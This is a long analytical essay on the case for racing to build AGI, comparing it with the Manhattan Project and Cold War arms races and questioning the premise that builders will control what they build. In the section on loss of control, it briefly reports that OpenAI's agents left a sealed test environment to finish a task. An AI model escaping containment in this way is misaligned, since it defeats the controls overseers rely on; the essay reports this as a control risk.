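# Racing to build AGI first: the nuclear weapons analogy and the problem of control

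## The argument for building a dangerous technology first

The racing argument holds that because someone will build a dangerous technology, the better party should build it first. People now make it mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. They usually support it with one historical case, the American race for the atomic bomb. The documentary record of that race starts with the *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, in which Einstein (1939) warned President Franklin D. Roosevelt that recent work on uranium might lead to "extremely powerful bombs of a new type".

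The work concerned fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a large enough mass of uranium, this becomes a self-sustaining chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had worked on chain reactions and wanted Einstein to sign the warning because Einstein was famous.

The letter is more tentative than its reputation suggests. Einstein thought a chain reaction almost certain but a bomb "much less certain", and he suspected that such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft. He asked only for someone Roosevelt trusted to keep the government in touch with the physicists, perhaps unofficially, and for a supply of uranium ore and some money to speed up the work in university laboratories. He mentioned Germany only in the last paragraph. It had stopped selling uranium from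 the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments. Einstein did not write that the United States should build the bomb before Germany could, but left Roosevelt to infer it.

The outbreak of war delayed delivery until October. The US National Archives, which holds Einstein's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt* (1939), credits it with launching what became the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb. The project itself began in 1942. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) puts its cost at $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. Most of that went on the engineering work of separating the rare fissionable form of uranium from the common one, manufacturing plutonium, and finding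 a way to detonate it. Three years after it began, the project had two working types of weapon. Its scientists exploded the first device in July 1945, in the Trinity test in the New Mexico desert, and in August the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Einstein supported building an American bomb because he believed that Germany might build one first. Germany never came close, and Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*.

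### Four premises and a conclusion

The case for racing to AGI is conditional in the same way. Written out, it runs:

1. Someone will build the technology, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.
3. Our having that advantage is better than a rival's having it.
4. Whoever builds the technology controls what it does.

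Therefore we should build it first.

If premise 1 is true, nobody can choose a world without the technology, and the remaining choice is who builds it first. Premise 2 makes the order matter. If coming second were nearly as good as coming first, a country could let its rival go ahead, watch what happened, and copy the result. Premise 3 is a judgement about governments and companies. People who make the argument tend to find it obvious in their own case, and it was obvious in 1939, when the rival was Nazi Germany.

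Premise 4 assumes that whoever builds the technology will decide what happens next. Speakers usually leave it out because nobody had to state it for the bomb. A bomb has no goals and stays where people put it until a person or an accident sets it off. Its owners had to worry about theft, accident and unauthorised use, which American officials group under the word "surety", but they didn't have to worry that the bomb would choose its own target. An analysis from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, finds no nuclear equivalent of this problem. Even the doomsday machine that people feared during the Cold War had no will of its own. Nuclear security is a matter of controlling people, whereas the developers of an advanced AI must also control a system that might outwit them.

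The argument depends on premise 4. Even if somebody will build AGI and the first AGI will be enormously powerful, it doesn't follow that the AGI will serve its builder's purposes, so without premise 4 there is little reason to prefer "ours" over "theirs". A defender of racing could instead claim that our side is more likely than the rival to keep control. That weaker premise might be enough, but it is a factual claim about how carefully each side builds, and a race puts pressure on both sides to be less careful.

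The four premises also don't quite establish the conclusion by themselves, because racing has its own dangers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three. The racer may lose to the rival anyway, or the race may start a war, and both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third is that humanity loses control of the AI altogether, which they think has no precedent in past arms races. Someone could accept every premise about rivals and advantage and still decline to race because they think racing makes premise 4 less likely to be true.

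### AGI, superintelligence and loss of control

AGI is AI that roughly matches a capable person across most mental work. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would far exceed humans in nearly all cognitive work, perhaps, as Rendall and colleagues put it, by as much as humans exceed frogs or field mice. They think ASI could follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that are good at AI research could help build successors that are even better at it. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many now expect this within a decade, and a few scholars maintain that AGI is already here.

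Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers meant it to have. Systems much simpler than an AGI can be misaligned. For example, a company might build software to recommend videos that viewers will like. Because liking is hard to measure, engineers train the software on minutes watched instead. The software then learns to recommend whatever keeps people watching, including clips that anger them and keep them up late. The company did not intend this, but it follows directly from what the company chose to measure.

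In this case the company can read the complaints and change the measure, or switch the recommender off. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Misalignment is common and often harmless, and it becomes loss of control only when the system is capable or widespread enough to prevent correction. The argument about premise 4 therefore concerns AGI and ASI far more than video recommendations. An essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, recounts how OpenAI's agents left a sealed test environment in July 2026 to finish a task. It concludes that surety looks much easier for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI.

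### The comparison in current use

According to an essay in War on the Rocks, analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but the comparison to nuclear weapons dominates in both government rhetoric and the press.

The plainest official version of the racing argument is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The Commission is a twelve-member body that advises Congress on relations with China, and its members approved the report unanimously. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The recommendation names two means, multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a "DX rating", which gives a project priority access to industrial supplies. Neither addresses how to keep the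 resulting system under control. The omission is more striking because the Commission defines AGI as a system that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. A year later the Commission extended premise 2 to quantum computing. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes its prediction that whoever leads in quantum and AI will control the encryption of the digital economy.

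The executive branch has used the same history. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where wartime workers had enriched uranium for the bomb, and announced the start of "Manhattan Project 2". WPLN, a Nashville public radio station, reported him as saying it was critical, "just like Manhattan Project 1", that the United States win the race. A photograph in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* shows Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, standing beside him at the news conference. That November a presidential order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for science, as an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025).

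People also compare AI development to other Cold War episodes. Liu and Widder (2026) note in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* that Senator Chuck Schumer adopted the phrase "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in early 2025. Commentators regularly compare the heads of AI companies to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Sam Altman drew a parallel himself when he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI in a 2015 email, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

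Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made a version of the argument that addresses control. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. In a 2026 essay, Amodei argued for pacing the development of the most advanced AI, but said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. They should therefore make that lead as large as possible, so that they have time to be careful. He treats the lead as a means to control, whereas the Commission's recommendation took control for granted. But it is hard to know when the lead is large enough to start slowing down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and found no one with a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a standing objection to any slowdown, so that the US never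 uses its lead to take more care.

### What an analogy can carry over

An argument from analogy holds that because one case had certain features and a certain outcome, a second case with the same features will probably have the same outcome. The inference is good only if the shared features produced the outcome in the first case. If two projects are both secret, expensive and frightening, for example, those similarities may be of little help in predicting how the second will end.

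Martin and Halina tested the claim that a crash programme will deliver AGI because one delivered the bomb. They asked what had made the wartime project work, and judged that AI in 2019 had none of those advantages. Physicists had done the hard science before 1942. The remaining problem was narrow, and the Trinity test made success unmistakable to everyone on the project. Refugees from Central Europe had gathered much of the world's expertise in one country, the government paid almost without limit, and fear of Hitler motivated the work.

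The 2019 argument now looks weak as a forecast that money could not buy rapid progress in AI. The largest technology companies spend far more on AI in a single year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. Rendall and colleagues describe a decade in which developers steadily improved performance by using more data and computing power. They made this progress without a theory of intelligence, but the lack of one still matters for premise 4. The designers of the bomb worked from principles they understood, while AI developers have no equivalent understanding of what makes their systems behave as they do.

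The Manhattan Project is fair evidence that a determined state can compress many years of engineering into a few, and that fear of a rival can drive a programme even when the rival is far behind. But it is not evidence that the builders of AGI will control it. The bomb's owners could control it, to the extent that they did, because it had no goals, and whether AGI will be similar in that respect is disputed. This doesn't show that the builders will fail, but it does mean that premise 4 needs evidence about AI systems themselves.

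The Manhattan Project is also persuasive as an example because it is famous, and Martin and Halina argue that people who invoke it "borrow the authority" of a success. The project produced working bombs, but it looks less successful as an attempt to manage a new technology. The United States used the bombs against civilian populations over the objections of many of the scientists. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists in Chicago had urged against any military use and had foreseen much of what came later, including the arms race, but they could not change the decision. The economic historian Adam Tooze makes a related complaint in Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026), whose title means "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project". He writes that talk of Los Alamos creates urgency and drama but also reassures readers, giving them a sanitised picture of the danger they are in.

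The choice of example also affects which questions people ask. Martin and Halina suggested the electrical grid as a better model for AI. The grid grew piecemeal, began under private ownership, caused long disputes over who should run it, and needed regulation before it could work at scale. Someone who starts from the grid will ask about standards, ownership and oversight, and may never ask who will build AGI first.

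## Will someone build it anyway?

The first premise of the racing argument, the inevitability premise, is that someone will build the technology whatever we do. Its most general form comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, it holds that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological development efforts continue.

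It is easy to forget that the conjecture applies only if people keep trying. How much they would have to stop is less clear. On a strict reading, only a general end to research would count, so a ban on one technology would merely delay that technology. On a looser reading, a lasting ban on one line of work might be enough. On either reading, the conjecture doesn't specify when a capability will arrive or who will build it, so one that took another thousand years would satisfy it. Bostrom also notes in *The Future of Humanity* that the growing scale of human organisation has created new opportunities for coordination, so he was hardly treating the future as beyond anyone's control.

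Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, used this premise to propose an AI project in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the record of a later lawsuit between them. Altman had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to recruit many of the fifty or so best people, pay them as a start-up would if the work succeeded, and let the technology belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied that evening that it was "probably worth a conversation", and they helped found OpenAI that December.

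The rival in this email is an American company, and Altman moved from "humanity will develop AI" to "Google should not be first" in a single sentence. He and Musk then added a competitor, OpenAI. By September 2017 its founders also feared one another. Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create "an AGI dictatorship", and added that the structure Musk wanted for OpenAI would let Musk become a dictator if he chose.

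Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, went through Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to find out why physicists had built something they knew to be so dangerous. He found motives that he now hears from AI developers. Some thought that scientific discoveries happen once they become possible, whether or not anybody wants them, and some thought that the enemy would build the bomb. States wanted it as a mark of national power. Even people who understood the physics could not quite believe in the worst outcome. Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity, told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in the atom could destroy the earth, but thought it unlikely that anyone would. Tallarita concludes that if ASI is feasible, people will very probably build it, for some of the same reasons.

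The prediction that someone will build ASI anyway is hard to dismiss, since it requires only that people keep behaving as they have before. But the motives that explain why one government builds it may not give others a reason to do so. If a government builds ASI for prestige, or because its advisers cannot imagine a disaster, the prediction comes true without showing why another government should have built it first. Tallarita also objects that once people accept that the bomb or ASI is inevitable, there is no point in asking whether they should build it.

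### Eventually, soon, or by a rival

The claim that AGI is coming anyway may mean that somebody will build it eventually, that somebody will build it soon, or that a rival will build it if we don't. People conflate these claims, but only the last one supports racing.

Suppose it were certain that AGI would exist by the year 2200. A government that knew this would have good reason to study how to control AGI, but no reason to build it by 2030. If nobody else was close, the government would lose little by waiting and would have more time for that study. Even a prediction that AGI will be built soon doesn't specify who will build it. If only one country can build AGI within ten years, then "someone will build it within ten years" is a prediction about that country's own behaviour, and its government can make the prediction false by stopping.

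The claim that a rival will build AGI anyway is about what the rival would do if we held back. The rival's current speed is only partial evidence for that. It may be moving fast because it reads our published research, steals our designs, or is afraid of us.

Physicists in wartime Britain made both kinds of claim. James Chadwick, who had won the Nobel Prize for discovering the neutron, realised in the spring of 1941 that a bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable". He recalled in 1969 thinking that everybody would have the same ideas before long and that "some country would put them into action". In the passage, which Tallarita quotes from Rhodes, Chadwick doesn't name the country or give a date. He started taking sleeping pills after this realisation and was still taking them 28 years later. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

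In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, thought that an atomic bomb would kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also thought it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing one. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale and that the most effective reply would be the threat of a similar weapon. This is a reason to build a bomb only if Germany has one or is going to have one.

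### The bomb Germany did not build

Rhodes believes nuclear physics had come so far that physicists were bound to discover fission, according to *Nová moc, stará vina* ("New power, old guilt"), Aktuálně.cz's Czech review of his book. That seems right. Two chemists found it in a Berlin laboratory in 1938, and within months physicists in several countries were extending the work. But a bomb also needed a government willing to pay for it, and the American programme took about 0.4% of national output in its most expensive year.

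Even the American government was slow to decide to build the bomb. Cirincione's *History of the Nuclear World, Part I* recounts that by the spring of 1940, the committee Roosevelt set up after Einstein's letter had allotted only $6,000, to buy graphite for experiments. Roosevelt was convinced to move faster only in 1941, by his informal science adviser, Vannevar Bush, and a set of British studies that included the Frisch–Peierls memorandum. The physicists who called the bomb inevitable were also persuading governments to build it.

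Germany started early, and its army took charge of uranium research in September 1939. In June 1942, as the American project was turning from research to construction, the German leadership decided against a full-scale effort. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists thought that a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the materials and workers for other weapons, and Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. A small research effort continued until 1945 without achieving a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team had achieved in Chicago in December 1942.

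The Allies did not know this. In 1943 the US Army set up the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the advancing Allied armies through Europe to find out how far German nuclear research had got. In Strasbourg in November 1944 its scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues. He concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. By then the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the first plutonium reactor at Hanford were running. The American project continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from it.

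For more than two years, then, the claim that had justified the project was false. Germany was not going to build the bomb, whatever the United States did, and neither was Japan, whose army and navy ran small separate programmes. The American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by as much as ten years. Without the war, and without scientists warning of Hitler, a president would have struggled to justify spending so much on an unproven weapon. A bomb built in the mid-1950s would also have come after Stalin's death in March 1953, when the prospects for international control might have been better. But the ten-year figure is a guess, and hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union might have led to a crash programme by 1948. Britain, which had its own project before the Americans were serious about theirs, might have gone ahead alone, more slowly. These are reasons to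 expect a bomb eventually, which is a much weaker claim than the one that had persuaded physicists to work at Los Alamos.

### The bomb the Soviet Union did build

The Soviet Union better supports the premise that someone will build it anyway. It was a rival that wanted the bomb, and it tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American officials had expected it to need about a decade.

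Much of that speed came from the American project. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed in 1942 that Western work on fission had disappeared from the journals. According to Boadu's *How the First Five Nuclear Powers Built Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*, he inferred that the other powers were secretly building a bomb. He wrote to Stalin that April, urging a Soviet effort. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* quotes the letter, in which he mocked the main objection he had met, that "it would be too good if the problem could be solved". Later Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed detailed designs to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

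Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, judged that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them. But the American project sped up the Soviet one in other ways too. Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked and led Stalin to order a crash programme within weeks. Without an American bomb to copy or fear, the Soviets would probably have taken even longer, though nobody can say how much longer.

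When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for atomic espionage in 1951, he told them that they had given the Soviets the bomb "years before our best scientists predicted". Berlinski points out in *A Reactor in Every Kitchen* that Kaufman assumed the Soviets would eventually get the bomb anyway. He considered the loss of those years worse than murder and blamed it for the aggression in Korea. Anyone who agrees that those years were so valuable has to count their loss against the American sprint as well as the spies, because the sprint produced the designs the spies stole.

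### The missile gap

American officials made a similar mistake about missiles, though they had far more information. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. That November a panel of experts warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA were predicting that the Soviets would have several hundred of these missiles, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. A force that size could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate. The United States hurried to build its own missiles.

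Daniel Ellsberg worked on the problem at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He and another young colleague declined to join its generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. In *The Doomsday Machine*, he recalled learning in 1961 that, according to a new intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union had four missiles, all at one site. The United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

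Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in the three years after their first test but chose not to. Those were the only years in which a crash effort might have let them disarm the United States. The analysts at RAND had assumed that the Soviets were bent on world conquest, like Hitler, and had inferred their plans from that. The American build-up may have brought about large missile forces roughly five years early, since the Soviets began their own build-up only later. The same thing had happened with bombers a few years before. American estimates put the Soviet long-range fleet in the hundreds, and the United States built more than 2,500 bombers in response, but the Soviet Union produced only 93 of the M-4, the new jet bomber behind much of the alarm.

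But the physicists of 1939 could not have known any of this. German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had uranium mines, Heisenberg, and a government that would have used the weapon. If there was even a one-in-ten chance of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, spending a fraction of one percent of national output to insure against it looks reasonable. It still looks reasonable now that we know the alarm was false, because we should judge a decision by what the decision-makers had reason to believe. People also underestimate rivals, as the estimate of a ten-year wait for the Soviet bomb shows, so it isn't safe to assume by default that a rival is probably not racing.

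I think the reply succeeds for 1941.

The justification for sprinting is weaker for 1943, when the Allies had spent heavily on the bomb and very little on finding out whether Germany was building one, and it fails after Strasbourg. A false alarm can justify a sprint only while nobody can check it, so anyone who sprints because of one has a duty to keep trying to check it and to stop once they learn it was false.

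### Is China racing?

Today the rival in this argument is usually China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, examined the evidence in a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction". He concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

Chinese official documents mostly support his view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It aims to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" for it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine,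 electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need.

Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a starting point and set out a roadmap to ASI. Transformer counters that these companies spend a fraction of what Western companies do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the comparison with Zhipu overstates the gap, because Alibaba has pledged at least 380 billion yuan (more than $50 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think it will need a body and experience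 of the physical world.

This evidence has limits. Published plans reveal little about secret ones, and a reader of American newspapers in 1943 would have found no sign of the Manhattan Project. Transformer's article also draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two sources are not independent. More seriously, China may be holding back because it has to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. With more of both, they might choose differently. A company can also reach ASI without a national race, by making each product a little better than the last.

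The evidence counts against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it is less informative about what Chinese companies would do over ten or fifteen years if American ones stopped. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that a race is under way spreads. American racing would then make the claim that China is racing true, much as American secrecy once alerted Flerov to the bomb project.

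### Who told Washington there was a race

Many of the people who warned of a Chinese lead stood to benefit from the warning. In 2017, two years after his email about Google, Altman warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018 while testifying about a privacy scandal at Facebook. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. His data company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Opponents of a 2024 Californian bill to require safety tests said that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

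Officials in the Biden administration came to think that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would keep a lasting advantage, and they restricted China's access to advanced chips partly for that reason. Several Trump officials reject the idea that AGI is imminent but still talk of a race, by which they mean getting the world to run on American chips and software. The two races call for opposite policies, with the first group wanting to keep chips from China and the second wanting to sell them.

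Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby to earlier groups that had privileged access to information, stood to gain from competitive policies, and exaggerated foreign threats. An interested party can still be right, and a contractor's profits are not evidence about Beijing's plans, but they are a reason to seek evidence from someone else.

### Few builders, many customers

The chance that someone will build ASI depends partly on how many developers are able to try. Suppose each of fifty developers independently has a one-in-five chance of going ahead after the leader stops. At least one will almost certainly do so. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about two in three, and five are few enough to negotiate with one another. These estimates assume that the developers decide independently, but developers who are racing mainly out of fear of each other might all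 stop together.

A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, but very few organisations can afford to train frontier models. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan. For now, the "someone" who would build AGI anyway means a handful of companies, most of them American and subject to the same government. If the US government stopped all the American companies, none of them would have a domestic rival to fear, and the claim that someone else would build AGI would depend on China.

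Commercial demand, however, pushes companies to keep developing AI, and the bomb had no comparable demand. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the government's role the crucial contrast between the two projects, because Washington started the bomb project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards. A government that is the only customer can end a programme by cutting its funding. AI developers have millions of customers and earn money from each improvement long before they reach AGI. An opinion essay in Common Dreams reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and that its founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion at the end of the first day's trading. Investors with that much money at stake would press a company to continue even if China had no AI industry.

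Commercial demand makes it much easier to believe that someone will build AGI soon than it ever was to believe the same of the bomb. It also gives each company reason to think its competitors will continue if it stops. The biographer Walter Isaacson, in an interview published by The Freedom Frequency, says that the people building AI feel trapped in a race that none of them can pause. But even if no company can stop alone, that doesn't mean they couldn't all stop together. Governments regularly make whole industries give up profitable products and practices, and customers today are paying for useful software, which does not have to become ASI.

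### Technologies that people held back

Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, thinks that people believe ASI is inevitable partly because it is easy to believe. Samuel Butler remarked in 1863 that machines were improving faster than humans, and the observation has become more striking since. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technologists who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The best evidence against a general law of inevitability is that people have sometimes not built things they could have built.

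Human cloning is one example of a technology that countries have not raced to develop. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996 and scientists in China cloned monkeys two decades later, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. Many countries ban human cloning, and few people want it. Restraint has been less complete with editing the genes of human embryos. The scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Other scientists condemned him, and no race followed.

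Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than people feared. President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, but nine have them now. Sweden worked on a bomb and gave it up, and South Africa dismantled the six it had built. Both countries did this even though they knew the weapon was possible and some of their rivals or neighbours had the means to build one.

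Biological weapons are the most instructive case because the United States gave them up and the Soviet Union built them anyway. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, the United States destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because its leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Yet the programme gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage, and the United States had little cause to regret its choice, because biological weapons were of limited military use to a country that already had nuclear arms.

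The main reason to doubt that these cases match AI is that countries gave up things they did not badly need. Human cloning offered little profit and Sweden could do without nuclear weapons, whereas AI promises money to companies and power to states at every stage of its development. AGI is also harder to define than a cloned person, because there is no agreed point at which a better coding assistant becomes AGI. And the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years under a treaty with no inspections, which is a discouraging precedent for an agreement about software.

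Restraint is easier for now than these objections suggest, because frontier training is so expensive that a ban has to cover only a few very large data centers and the companies that supply them. That may change, since Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, expect better algorithms to eventually let people develop ASI on widely accessible hardware. If they are right, a ban could hold for years or decades but would then have to cover many more people.

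## What being first is supposed to gain

The second premise of the racing argument is that building AGI first brings benefits. Those who want the United States to be first hope to deny China a decisive advantage, let democracies set the rules for AI, and gain time that American developers can spend on safety. A lead that serves one of these aims may do little for the others.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stark case for denying China the advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He expected superintelligence to give its owner complete dominance over countries without it. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces, he claimed that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", and that its holder could wipe out a rival's military power without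 significant casualties. If he is right, the United States must not come second, because China could then impose whatever terms it liked.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic put more weight on rules and allies. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman point out that such language gives the Chinese and Russian governments a clear reason to fear for their security.

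Anthropic's *2028* (2026) covers all three aims. The company wants American models to be 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028. To get there, it asks for tighter controls on chips and an end to unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. It expects the leading countries to shape the norms for AI, and thinks talks with China about safety will go best if the United States is far ahead. It warns that in a neck-and-neck race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit from most of these measures.

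Unlike Aschenbrenner, Anthropic does not promise a final victory. It calls the competition a continuing contest and thinks the word "race" falsely implies a finish line. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same point to limit the case for hurrying. Nobody talks about a race for GDP, because no country ever wins, and a country that falls behind can catch up later. Coming second in AI is a catastrophe only if the winner can stop everyone else from catching up.

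Keeping China from dominating the United States requires the smallest lead, and perhaps none. If a narrow lead is not decisive, the United States can do this by staying close behind. Setting rules depends on allies and customers as well as on having the best model. To gain time for safety, the leader must know how long its lead is and be willing to give it up, and in formal models of the race, leaders do not always do so.

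### From a lead to dominance

Several things have to happen before a better AI model gives its owner dominance over a nuclear power. First, AI systems must take over most of the research that improves AI, so that progress suddenly speeds up, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. The leader must then pull so far ahead that its rival cannot catch up in time. It must turn better software into factories, weapons and intelligence gathering. Finally, it must be able to stop nuclear retaliation, or the rival could still destroy the leader's cities.

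IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow once one side automates its AI research. If the leader automates six months before its rival, and its research then runs ten times as fast, it will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the rival automates. It could use that progress to interfere with the rival's AI programme and to build up its own industry and armed forces.

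In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei pictures the result as a country of 100 million geniuses in a data center. Ten million each could work on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and so on. He thinks a nation three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War.

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that ASI could bring this kind of advantage, but think the jump in military capability would have to be extremely fast. If it were gradual, other states would see it coming and either build their own systems or interfere with the leader's.

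The jump might not be fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that AI at some level would dominate AI at every lower level, including the one just below. But level 30 might dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. Coming first would then be worth little without a long lead. A long lead is hard to build if each improvement takes more resources than the last, and a follower can learn from the leader's models. But AI systems might keep finding more efficient ways to train their successors, and nobody yet knows how soon those gains would run out.

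An intelligence explosion could carry the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone responded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the leader is also more likely to lose control of its own systems when progress is very fast, and that a government that has lost control of its AI has no advantage. So premise 2 is most plausible in the same circumstances that make premise 4, that the builder stays in control, least plausible.

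### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Nuclear powers deter one another by making sure some of their weapons would survive a surprise attack. They put missiles on submarines and trucks, keep bombers ready to fly, and bury warheads in hardened sites. An attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying nearly all of these weapons at once or by building an almost perfect defence.

James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks both are unlikely even with superintelligence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he points out that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps. Sensors would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, and missiles would have to reach them at the same moment. Nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. AI might improve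 each part, but it would have no data to calculate the plan's overall chance of working.

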